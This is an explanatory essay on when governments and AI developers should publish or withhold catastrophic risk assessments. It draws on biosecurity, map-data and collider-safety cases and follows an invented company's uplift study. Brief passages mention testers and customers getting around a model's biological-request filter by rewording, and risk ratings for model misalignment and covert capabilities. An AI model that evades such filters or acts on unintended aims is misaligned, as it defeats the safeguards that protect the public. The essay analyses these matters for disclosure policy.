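# When to publish and when to withhold assessments of catastrophic risk: norms for governments and AI developers

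## What is a catastrophic risk assessment, and what are the choices about publishing it?

A catastrophic risk assessment is a document that identifies a hazard capable of causing mass death or comparable damage, estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, and judges whether the safeguards against it are adequate. Governments have long written them about pandemics, reactor accidents and dam failures, and in the past few years AI companies have begun to write them about their own products. The meaning of "catastrophic" varies. Some laws tie it to a number of deaths or a sum of money. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the word in its plain sense in its safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), to cover harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems.

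An organization that writes such an assessment must decide whether to publish it. A published assessment may help outside readers prepare for the danger or find mistakes in the analysis, but it may also help an attacker. Specialists call true information that can cause or enable harm an information hazard.

AI developers' assessments use some specialized terms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes foundation models as general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can run many different applications. Frontier models, or frontier AI, are the most capable foundation models at a given time. Developers do not program a frontier model's abilities one by one, so they have to test it to find out what it can do. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would help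 cause catastrophic harm. In biology, such tests include benchmarks (fixed sets of questions), red-teaming (experts trying to draw harmful help out of the model) and uplift studies (comparisons of people who have the model with people who do not), according to *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers.

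Developers report on this work in several kinds of document. A safety framework is a published policy on how the company will assess and manage catastrophic risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy. A system card accompanies a particular model and describes the tests run on it and their results. Every three to six months, Anthropic also issues a risk report that covers its deployed models together and gives the company's overall judgment of the danger.

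Larkfield, a company invented for this example, is about to release a new model and has run an uplift study. Science graduates with no laboratory experience attempted a harmless written exercise that stood in for one stage of a dangerous biological task. Half used the model and half used ordinary internet search. The group with the model did somewhat better, though nobody in either group finished. Larkfield now has to decide what to say publicly about the results.

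### The parts of an assessment

Larkfield's assessment starts with a threat model, which describes who could cause the harm and how. Here, the threat is a person with some scientific education and no state backing who gets an AI model's help with a stage that used to require an expert. The choice of threat model limits what the rest of the assessment can show. For instance, Anthropic's policy distinguishes two biological dangers. In the first, a model helps people with basic technical backgrounds make known kinds of weapon. In the second, a well-funded team develops a new weapon by using a model in place of specialists, of whom the world has perhaps hundreds. Larkfield's study of graduates provides evidence about the first danger but almost none about the second.

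The evidence comes next. For a dam this would be inspection records and flood data, and for Larkfield it is the study. A score alone is hard to interpret. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, cites reports that rate a model "above human average" without defining how expert those humans were. A reader of Larkfield's study would need to know how many people took part, what they already knew and what the comparison group could use. OpenAI's framework measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so a developer that compares its model with last year's chatbots is measuring something different.

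An assessment must also describe the safeguards and their known weaknesses. Larkfield has a filter that blocks dangerous biological requests, and its testers have found a way around it. Attackers would most like to read this part of an assessment, but it is also where outsiders are most likely to find that the writers have fooled themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a real case. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its blocking filters had not run from May 2025 until April 2026 on the platforms its contractors used to rate and test models. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic's review of the transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse. But in February 2026, while the filters were still off, the company had published a risk assessment that did not consider those platforms. It has since raised its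 rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

As those ratings show, assessments often express likelihood and severity in words rather than probabilities, and support the rating with a chain of argument. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its rating for misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) on eight numbered claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anyone who sees only the final rating cannot tell which claim it depends on most, or how much it would change if one of them were wrong.

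The wording of thresholds matters as much. In the frameworks that METR collected, OpenAI sets its "High" level for biology at "meaningful" help to novices, and counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. Microsoft treats a person with a science education as medium-skilled. It rates meaningful help to that person as "High", and reserves "Critical" for cases such as significantly lowering the barriers for a low-skilled actor. Larkfield's graduates did "somewhat better". Whether that counts as meaningful is a judgment that may have considerable regulatory and commercial consequences.

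The last component is the decision whether to release the model, delay it, restrict who can use it or add safeguards. Anthropic's policy commits the company to explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and leaves the final decision to its chief executive and a designated safety officer. The decision should be considered separately from the findings because a reader may accept all of Larkfield's findings and still think Larkfield was wrong to release the model.

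### Who writes assessments, and what else they want

Ministries, regulators and the companies whose products create the hazard produce risk assessments. All three have reasons to publish or withhold them that have nothing to do with safety.

A health ministry that publishes a frightening assessment of pandemic risk strengthens its case for a larger budget, but readers may also learn from it that the ministry never bought the stockpile it was supposed to hold. A regulator that licensed a chemical plant has some reason to withhold the plant's weaknesses, since readers will ask why it granted the license. But it may also want to publish them because the operator has been ignoring its private warnings.

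Companies' motives for withholding are better documented. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, list four worries that could keep a developer from reporting: losing intellectual property, damaging its reputation, facing legal liability, and taking on business risks that competitors avoid by not reporting. They add that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Larkfield, for example, could have avoided a good deal of trouble by not running its study.

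Publishing also has commercial benefits. A warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its capability, and a candid report may reassure customers and legislators. Large sums can be at stake. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 raised more than $81 billion. Investors now have a stake in how the company's assessments read, which makes it harder to take a company's word for its own safety, though this does not show that money shaped any particular sentence in them. Bommasani and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the history of consumer products and energy, where they see value in using industry's expertise while having someone independent check its safety claims.

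Safety and commercial reasons for withholding text often apply to the same paragraph. In its risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, Anthropic said it redacted some text because it would have increased the risk of misuse, and some because it was too commercially sensitive for the public benefit to justify publishing it. Readers can't tell from a black bar which reason applies. The company's current policy is to disclose that each redaction exists and to aim to justify it briefly, which at least gives readers a reason they can dispute.

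### Four choices that people run together

The author of a risk assessment makes at least four choices about disclosure: whether to publish, which components to publish, when, and who gets to see the rest. People arguing about disclosure tend to consider only two positions, openness and secrecy. Suppose a critic demands that Larkfield tell the public about its study, and Larkfield replies that the test materials are too sensitive to print. Both may be right, because the critic is asking whether to publish, while Larkfield is answering a question about which components to publish.

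If the law allows it, Larkfield can choose **whether** to publish at all. Staying silent can do harm even when nobody notices, because other developers may be about to run into the same problem without warning.

Publishers must choose which parts of an assessment to release, because some would help an attacker more than others. The Frontier Model Forum would generally publish a study's research question, its participants' expertise and its main findings. It would share fully specified threat models only with trusted experts, and specific model vulnerabilities only with those who need them to act. The Forum also lets the amount of disclosure depend on the result. Some of the experts it consulted want more transparency than usual when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. When a model has crossed a danger threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little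 more than an overall risk level. This is a sensible precaution, but it gives the public the least detail about the most dangerous models.

**When.** Kolt and colleagues ask whether disclosure should come a set number of days before or after a model's release, or when the model reaches some level of capability or risk, which is harder to define. A deadline tied to release can come late, because developers use their models internally first. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. The timing may also differ between parts of an assessment. Larkfield could announce its headline finding at once and describe the hole in its filter only after closing it.

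Material that is unfit for the public may still be suitable for selected readers. Kolt and colleagues would send evaluation results and descriptions of safeguards to governments, other developers and independent experts, but would send details of how a company builds its models only to governments. They want government recipients to be able to keep the information secure, understand it, act on it and judge it impartially. Sending Larkfield's study to a regulator that lacks the staff to read it would be a poor substitute for publishing it, even if the regulator kept it secure. Outside reviewers can also be given material that the public doesn't see. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, using a version with five passages that the public version lacks and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions.

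### From full publication to classification

Between printing everything and locking everything away lies a range of options, which the table applies to Larkfield.

| Option | What the public learns | What Larkfield would do |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Everything in the assessment | Print the study, the test materials and the way around its filter |
| Redacted version | The original text, with visible gaps | Print the assessment with the test materials and the filter's weakness blacked out |
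| Summary | The author's account of the main points | Announce that the model gives novices some help, and that a filter reduces the risk |
| Notice of existence | That an assessment exists, and perhaps its date | State that it has assessed biological risk |
| Confidential filing | Possibly nothing | Send the whole document to a regulator |
| Classification | Usually nothing | Hand the findings to a government, which restricts them by law |

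A redacted report shows readers where material was removed, while a summary does not. The table of contents in Anthropic's February 2026 report, for example, included an entire appendix marked as redacted, so anyone could ask what was in it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on outside evaluators who work within AI companies, finds that detailed reports give readers more information for judging whether a company's planned fixes are adequate. Detailed reports also take more work and are more likely to expose vulnerabilities or trade secrets. With a summary, the developer and the evaluator may disagree about which findings to include.

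Confidential filing works best when the secret is useful to a few people who can act on it. Delaney and colleagues recommend it for a company's defenses against its own staff, since a public account could help a malicious employee get around them. When a detail is too hazardous to publish, *STREAM (ChemBio)* allows attestation, in which a third party examines the material and publicly vouches for it. Classification, which only a government can impose, goes further than any of these because it carries legal penalties.

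The options can also be combined. The British government keeps a classified national security risk assessment and publishes a risk register based on it. Larkfield could publish a summary, file the full study with a regulator and let an outside reviewer comment on both.

### Publishing an assessment and other kinds of disclosure

A developer such as Larkfield can publish an assessment of a model without releasing the model. Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview while declining to make the model generally available. Its August risk report describes an internal model, "Model 2", which the company has no plans to release. A single assessment can also cover different degrees of access. A later Anthropic system card describes one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and is for a small number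 of trusted partners.

Publishing a finding also doesn't require publishing the full research methods. Larkfield can report that its graduates did somewhat better with the model, and describe the design of the trial, without printing the exercise they attempted, but other researchers will then find it harder to repeat the study.

In its safety framework, Larkfield sets out what it promises to do if a model reaches a given level of danger, and in its assessment it reports whether this model has reached that level. A company can publish a good framework and never disclose how its models measure up to it. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a policy proposal from June, would have developers publish a safety framework, a system card with each covered release or major new capability, and a risk report at least every six months. The regular report can cover what system cards miss. *What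 Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that if reporting follows the release cycle, internal uses of AI that do not feed into a particular release may go unreported.

Finally, an incident report describes something that has already happened. Delaney and colleagues treat it separately from periodic risk reporting, and its deadlines are much shorter. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) similarly describes attempts at misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. If Larkfield caught a user trying to get past its filter for a malicious purpose, that would be an incident, whereas its uplift study is evidence about what such a user might achieve. Incidents can still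 lead a developer to change its assessment. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests.

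## When does publishing a risk assessment help an attacker?

The security case for withholding a risk assessment depends on four claims: someone who wants to cause the harm will read it, it will tell them something new, they have the skill and materials to act on it, and defenders cannot fix the weakness before an attack. If any of these claims is false, publication does little to help an attacker. In practice each is true to some degree, and people who argue about disclosure often have evidence for only one or two.

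### Hostile readers

Some groups have wanted to kill on a large scale. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, tried to spray anthrax bacteria over central Tokyo in 1993 and released nerve gas in the city's metro in 1995. In *Biotechnology and Bioterrorism*, Chyba and Greninger take the anthrax attempts as evidence that some terrorists will try a mass biological attack, even if Aum was not competent enough to succeed.

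Such groups are rare, and analysts tend to overcount them. Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons specialist at the University of Maryland, checked a well-known table of 18 attacks on crops and livestock for a workshop paper published in the Institute of Medicine's *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply* (2006). He found that eleven or twelve were not attacks as the table described them. Several were false allegations or bluffs, and in one a man had killed his neighbor's animals. Leitenberg knew of only two cases since 1945 of someone deliberately putting a pathogen or toxin into American food. The larger, at a salad bar in Oregon in 1984, caused 751 recorded illnesses and no recorded deaths.

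Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association told the same workshop that disturbed or malicious individuals, who copy crimes they see in the news, are a concern as well as terrorists. His evidence was thin. He cited the number of Google results for "copycat" and "Columbine", and quoted a professor who called the relationship between news coverage and copycat crime unknown. But for a hazard that could kill a million people, one capable and malicious reader is enough, and nobody can rule out that one exists. Foreign governments can read these documents too, and some have much better laboratories than Aum had.

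### What the attacker did not already know

Publishing a risk assessment helps an attacker if it provides marginal uplift, which is help beyond what is already available. An assessment full of alarming facts gives no uplift if the same facts are in a textbook. The best-known attempt to measure uplift concerned maps. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American agencies hurriedly removed maps and other location data from their websites, with little guidance. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency then asked the RAND Corporation, a research institute, whether the data had been dangerous.

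Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004), in *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, imagined a range of attacks on American targets and worked out what an attacker would need to know for each. They also searched more than 5,000 federal websites, identified 465 programs that published location data, and chose the 629 datasets that looked most likely to describe critical sites. For comparison, they examined more than 300 other sources, including companies, universities and foreign organizations.

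RAND's press release *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004) describes a study of 629 federal datasets. Fewer than 6% looked useful to an attacker, and only four, fewer than 1%, were both useful and hard to find elsewhere. Agencies had already withdrawn those four by the time of the press release. The researchers found none that an attacker would have needed. Because they had deliberately picked datasets that looked sensitive, the share of useful datasets among all federal geospatial data was presumably lower.

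Campaigners for open government welcomed the result. *Government Web Secrecy Doesn't Provide Security* (Moulton 2004) took it as proof that the removals had been unnecessary. But RAND's researchers would not rule out that the data gave attackers some special benefit, and they did not examine what an attacker might learn by combining datasets.

The low percentages for maps also don't apply to risk assessments. RAND distinguished between choosing a target, for which information is abundant, and planning an attack, for which it is scarce. Attackers would struggle to find details such as a little-known choke point in a power grid, the internal layout of a plant or its current security arrangements. Few maps contain these details, but a competent risk assessment of a power grid will identify the choke points because that is its purpose.

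RAND's method applies to other cases more readily than its figures do. RAND told agencies to ask three questions in order. Would the information help someone choose a target or plan an attack? Could that person get it elsewhere, for instance by visiting the site? Would withholding it harm legitimate users more than it would improve security? Those users include sailors who need charts and people who want to know what a nearby plant stores. Few of the 629 datasets reach the third question, which helps because RAND found no good way to put a value on public access.

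### Kinds of information hazard

Information that is already public can still do some harm. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classifies the ways true information causes damage, and four of its types apply to risk assessments.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. PRI (2016), an American radio network, reported that scientists in California had found a new strain of the bacterium that causes botulism. They announced the discovery but withheld the sequence because no antidote existed for the strain's toxin. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. For example, the idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb and the news that somebody had built one were both valuable to a capable physicist.

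An attention hazard arises when a publication makes a dangerous possibility more prominent, even if it was already public. An attacker has to search among countless ways to do harm. Bostrom points out that the better defenders are at focusing on their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions become to an enemy. A template hazard comes from an example that others can imitate. Bostrom mentions cases like a company's way of organizing its work or a bad role model, but a fully worked attack scenario could also serve as a template.

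Larkfield's assessment could pose all four hazards. Its test materials are data. The finding that a model helps at one particular stage is an idea, and announcing it draws attention to that stage. The written exercise could become a template for somebody's training. Redaction works well against data hazards but badly against attention hazards, because the headline finding is enough to draw attention. Redaction may even make matters worse by showing an attacker where to look. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide something may infer that it is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

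Bostrom did not try to estimate how often these harms occur or how they compare with the benefits of publishing. Any public warning draws attention to its subject, so someone who objects to publishing because of attention hazards should be able to say which readers would otherwise have overlooked the danger.

Facts that are harmless separately may become harmful when an expert collects them, throws out the errors and ranks the rest. American restrictions on chemical plants' accident data reflect this worry about compilation. RAND did not rule out the danger, but wanted anyone who raised it to explain how an attacker would use the particular pieces. Without that condition, officials could withhold almost anything, because almost any fact could be part of some compilation. A reasonable test is how much work the compilation saves an attacker. It adds little if a competent stranger could assemble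 the same material in an afternoon, but if twenty specialists took a year over it, it may be the most dangerous part of the document.

### From reading to doing

A document can be new to an attacker and still be of no practical help. Aum Shinrikyo wanted to use biological weapons and had read about them, but failed. According to Leitenberg, it never obtained the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin, and its anthrax was a harmless vaccine strain. Leitenberg also judged nearly all online instructions for making the toxin to be useless, apart from professional journal papers.

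According to RAND, terrorists can choose among many targets and methods, and if they lack the details for one plan, they can switch to another that requires fewer. Any single missing fact is therefore less of an obstacle, which weakens the case for withholding it. But this flexibility also makes a published ranking of easy methods more dangerous, because attackers can use it to choose which plan to switch to.

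A published document also remains available as readers' abilities change. Someone who could not understand a technical appendix in 2006 can now ask an AI model to explain it, and Larkfield's study suggests that such help is of some use. Authors who rely on readers being unable to use a document are therefore predicting what readers will be able to do many years from now.

### Whether hiding a weakness works

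Computer security specialists say there is "no security through obscurity", because outsiders who can inspect a system will find its flaws and help fix them. Military people give the opposite advice, that "loose lips sink ships". *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) argues that each is right in some settings. It sorts disclosures into four cases, according to whether they help attackers a little or a lot and whether they help defenders a little or a lot.

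| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: disclosure hardly matters | Open source: disclose |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep secret | Information sharing: tell defenders, and try not to tell attackers |

*Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) noted that Swire's model rates how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders only as high or low. The model therefore cannot determine whether to publish when both are high.

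Secrecy protects some defenses for longer than others. A hidden trap on an army base may well catch the first intruder, but it is much less useful against the hundredth if earlier intruders escaped and told others about it. Secrecy weakens as attacks become more frequent and as attackers learn more from each attempt and share more of what they learn. It lasts longer when defenders can keep changing the defense, because what attackers have learned goes out of date. Secrecy is a poor way to protect firewalls and mass-market software, since attackers can easily probe them again and again.

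A dam is more like the army base, because attackers can't practice on it and an unpublished weakness may stay hidden for years. A customer can try a thousand rewordings of a forbidden request on Larkfield's filter and post the one that works, which makes the filter more like the firewall. Keeping the weakness secret therefore only gives Larkfield some time to fix it. Deadlines for disclosing software flaws are based on the same reasoning.

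Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity objected that Swire treated computer and physical security as basically alike. Aitel wrote that people notice when someone steals their chair but may not know that someone has hacked them. This is a serious problem for Swire's hope that defenders will adapt, because a defender who never notices an attack has no reason to change anything.

Disclosure also has to reach someone who can fix the flaw. Swire expects it to help defenders least in an army, where commanders know who is on their side and can order a fix in private, and most when the defenders are numerous outsiders whom nobody commands and who can't be told without also telling the attackers. Only Larkfield can fix its own filter. If other developers' filters have the same hole, a private warning to a dozen companies would reach nearly everyone who needs it. A company may also have commercial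 reasons to prefer a private warning, which Swire discusses separately in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*.

### Putting numbers on the choice

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hazard kills an average of 10 people a year and an agency has written an assessment of it. The agency guesses that publishing the full assessment would raise attackers' success by 10%, while better defenses would reduce losses by 4%. The net effect would be about 6% more deaths, or 0.6 a year. If the agency removed the ranked list of weak points, which is the part most useful to attackers, their success would rise by only 1%, but the reduction in losses from better defenses would fall to 3%. There would then be about 0.2 fewer deaths a year. On these guesses, publishing the redacted version is better than publishing nothing, and publishing nothing is better than publishing everything.

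Different guesses give different answers:

| Version published | Attackers' gain | Defenders' gain | Change in deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, original guesses | 10% | 4% | 0.6 more |
| List removed, original guesses | 1% | 3% | 0.2 fewer |
| Full, if the list is already on the internet | 1% | 4% | 0.3 fewer |
| Full, if defenders respond vigorously | 10% | 13% | 0.3 fewer |
| List removed, if attackers can reconstruct it | 5% | 3% | 0.2 more |

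If the list is already online, removing it from the assessment protects nobody and results in 0.1 more deaths a year than publishing it. But the authors may be unsure whether it is online. If the probability that it is online is *p*, full publication changes expected deaths per year by 0.6(1 − *p*) − 0.3*p*, or 0.6 − 0.9*p*. The redacted version changes them by −0.2, so full publication does better only if *p* is above about 89%. Authors who are 75% sure that the list is online should therefore still remove it.

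*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a review written for AI companies by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, points out that a publisher can release withheld information later but cannot take back a disclosure. This is a good reason to start with the redacted version when the guesses are poor. The decision still needs to be revisited, because people could die while defenders wait for the missing information, and those deaths can't be reversed either.

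Changing the baseline of 10 deaths a year would change the size of the answer but not which option is better. For a catastrophic hazard, however, 10 deaths a year could mean a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an event that kills a million people, and no record of past events would show whether publication had raised that chance by 6%. The calculation is still worth doing because whoever does it has to state which guess the decision depends on, and others can then challenge that guess.

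In June 2005, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2005) reported that a commission of scientists and former security officials had advised against withholding all unclassified research that might help adversaries. Officials may be tempted to do so when they can't quantify the risk. The commission accepted that adversaries might benefit from openness, but thought openness important enough to security to justify the risk. In 2017, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, took a similar position on classified material. It wrote in its guidance that eliminating risk entirely is "not an acceptable basis" for deciding what to classify, because agencies that try will classify too much and share too little. It advised them to reduce the likelihood and severity of harm instead. FAS agreed with the principle but complained that the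 guidance gave no examples of information that an official trying to eliminate risk would classify and one trying to manage it would release. Without examples, officials can claim to follow the guidance while classifying as much as before.

### The milk paper

Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University modeled a terrorist attack on the American milk supply with botulinum toxin, an extremely potent poison. They estimated that such an attack could poison hundreds of thousands of people, and recommended precautions such as locking tanks and trucks. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* planned to publish the paper on May 30, 2005. Shortly before then, Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the Department of Health and Human Services, called it a "road map for terrorists" and asked the journal to hold it back. According to CBS News' *Poisoned Milk Report Concerns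 Feds*, he objected that the paper gave too much detail about vulnerable areas of milk supply, processing and distribution.

Academy representatives met the officials in June and then decided to publish the paper, which appeared later that month without substantive changes, according to BioEd Online. Bruce Alberts, the Academy's president, argued that a terrorist would learn nothing useful from it about the dose, and that anything else important in it was already on the web. He also thought publication could help defense, because many of the government's food protection guidelines were voluntary and publicity might persuade more of the industry to follow them. The department still disagreed. Its spokesman said that the department, not the Academy, would have to deal with the consequences if they were dire.

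Alberts's point about the web is a better answer to the worry about new facts than to the worry about compilation, and Simonson was objecting to a paper that compiled the weak points. But Simonson objected very late. Wein had discussed the work with federal officials and the dairy industry the previous autumn, sent the paper to a department official who asked for it, and heard nothing more. Wein described the scenario in the *New York Times* on the day the journal had planned to publish the paper, and by mid-June copies were circulating widely. Blocking it at that stage would mainly have kept it out of the scientific record, where other researchers could correct it.

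Leitenberg and George Smith, another critic, opposed censoring Wein's paper but wanted scientists to rebut it. They said that the terrorist manual Wein cited explained only in the most general terms how to get a toxic strain, and that the black-market toxin laboratory in his scenario was not known to exist. They thought he might have overstated the consequences by a factor of a billion. If they were even roughly right, the paper gave attackers much less help than the department feared, and its main danger was that it would frighten people.

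Secrecy had contributed to the error. The risk depended heavily on how much of the toxin pasteurization destroys. Detlefsen told the Institute of Medicine's workshop that government research from the 1950s and a more recent study had found that pasteurizing milk removed nearly all the danger. Neither study was public, so Wein had relied on experiments with canned vegetables and soup. The Academy learned only in its talks with officials that the industry had improved pasteurization since 2001. Weingart, Schreiber and colleagues later ran the experiment openly and reported in *The Case of Botulinum Toxin in Milk* (2010) that standard pasteurization inactivated at least 99.5% of the toxin in every form they tested. It was a single laboratory-scale study of two toxin types, but an attacker who read it would have less reason to try the plan. Publishing the earlier results would have made the milk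 supply look like a worse target and might have prevented the dispute.

### The bird flu papers

The milk paper came out two days before the first scheduled meeting of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the health secretary had ordered to advise on such research. The board faced a harder case in late 2011. Two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. In December the board advised *Science* and *Nature* to publish the general findings without the details needed to repeat the work.

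The argument for withholding was stronger than it had been in the milk case. The missing details were a data hazard, and the work was new. The readers most able to repeat it were professional virologists, some of whom might work for hostile governments or in careless laboratories. A virus that spread easily among people could do far more damage than poisoned milk.

The case for publishing was also stronger. Laboratories that monitor flu in birds wanted to know which genetic changes to look for, and a weapon maker would want to copy the same changes. Leaving them out would have reduced the benefit to defenders as well as the help to attackers. In Swire's terms, this was a case for information sharing, and the board wanted the details to reach scientists and health officials who needed them. But nobody had a working system for deciding who qualified, sending them the material across borders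 and keeping it from spreading further.

In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its advice, voting unanimously to publish the Wisconsin paper and 12 to 6 to publish the Dutch one. The Dutch results looked less alarming after revision because the paper now made clear that ferrets infected through the air had not died. Both papers were in print by the end of June, about six months after the board first objected. The researchers had meanwhile voluntarily suspended the experiments, and did not lift the moratorium until January 2013. By then much of the argument was about whether anyone should do such work at all.

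## What does publication do for safety that confidential reporting cannot?

Publishing a risk assessment can improve safety because outsiders may find mistakes in it, people in danger can prepare, readers can hold the author to what it wrote, and other institutions can learn from it. But an author who fears helping attackers can propose showing the whole assessment only to a regulator or a trusted reviewer. If that works as well, publication adds danger with no safety benefit.

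### Checking the analysis

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that this is the chance only if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The report gives only the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound, so a reader has to estimate the chance that the argument is flawed and the chance of catastrophe if it is. If both are 1 in 1,000, the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the probability of catastrophe. The total is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

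This affects where to focus effort in a safety review. Refining the analysis until it gives a risk of one in a trillion hardly moves the reader's estimate from one in a million. If independent checking instead cuts the chance of a flaw in the analysis to one in 10,000, the estimate falls to about one in ten million.

Ord and colleagues thought 1 in 1,000 was an optimistic guess for the chance of a flaw. They cite research on medical journals, which had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. The researchers estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The gap also suggests that most flawed papers are never read carefully enough for anyone to find the flaw, which is a reason to doubt that publication catches errors by itself.

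If a report gives a middling estimate of a risk, a flaw in the report could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. But when the claimed risk is almost zero, practically any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues accept the objection that their argument applies to itself. They calculate that even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk still becomes about one in ten million.

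The formula matters much less when the claimed risk is large. If a report puts the risk at 10%, a small chance of error barely changes that estimate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that people who warn of disaster from AI claim probabilities "very far from tiny". But AI developers often claim that a particular risk is low, and their arguments can fail at many points. Anthropic's August rating for misalignment rested on eight claims. If a rating needed all eight to be true, and each had an independent 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one was false would be about 8%.

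### Particle colliders

The physicists who reviewed the safety of particle colliders had to defend very small probabilities in public. One worry about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, was that it might make strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. A 1999 analysis, which became a key part of the collider's safety report, was based on the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space without destroying the stars. It put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation.

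Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in that argument. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of a flaw is about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the analysis reported. The argument did have a flaw, because it relied on the Earth's survival, which is poor evidence of safety. Even if such disasters were common, anyone able to study the question would be living on a planet that had escaped them. Max Tegmark, a cosmologist, and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who later classified information hazards, noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. They corrected for it using data on when planets formed, and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion a year.

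The outsiders found a bad argument rather than a real danger, and they took five years to find it, which might have been too long if the danger had been real. Still, the physicists who wrote and used the safety report had missed the problem, and it is hard to imagine a laboratory putting a philosopher of luck and survival on a confidential review panel. Confidential reviewers can see more material than the public and check the arithmetic at least as well, but publication also reaches people whom nobody thought to ask.

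The review of the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, was better argued. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed the fear that the collider would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. They argued that several physical theories predict that such black holes would evaporate at once. In case that was wrong, they argued that a black hole that didn't evaporate probably couldn't shed its electric charge either, so any that cosmic rays made would already have done visible damage. In case that was wrong too, they calculated that either a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last anyway, or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

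The collider's published safety review concluded that there was no significant risk, without giving a probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰. A number that small is almost uninformative, because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is much larger. Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and that the chance of a flaw was only 1 in 10,000. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good argument for a figure that low. The collider has since run for years without incident, but by Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning this is limited evidence of safety, because only survivors could observe it.

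### The reactor studies

Nothing in a collider review helps an attacker. The American reactor studies are a harder test, because their author had strong reasons to withhold them.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1957 it published WASH-740, which estimated that the worst reactor accident its experts could imagine would kill 3,400 people and injure 43,000. *Time* magazine later judged that the study had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any other argument. In 1964 the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC asked for an update. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts that the new figures were worse, simply because reactors had grown.

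The AEC hoped that low probabilities would put the figures in context. One contractor could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation, which would allow two a year among 1,000 reactors. Another method gave a probability so low that a reactor running since the time of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. The staff considered both estimates useless, and the AEC published nothing. It turned down requests from antinuclear groups and Senator Mike Gravel. In 1973 a lawyer for the antinuclear groups threatened to sue, and the AEC released the update, whose worst case was perhaps 45,000 deaths.

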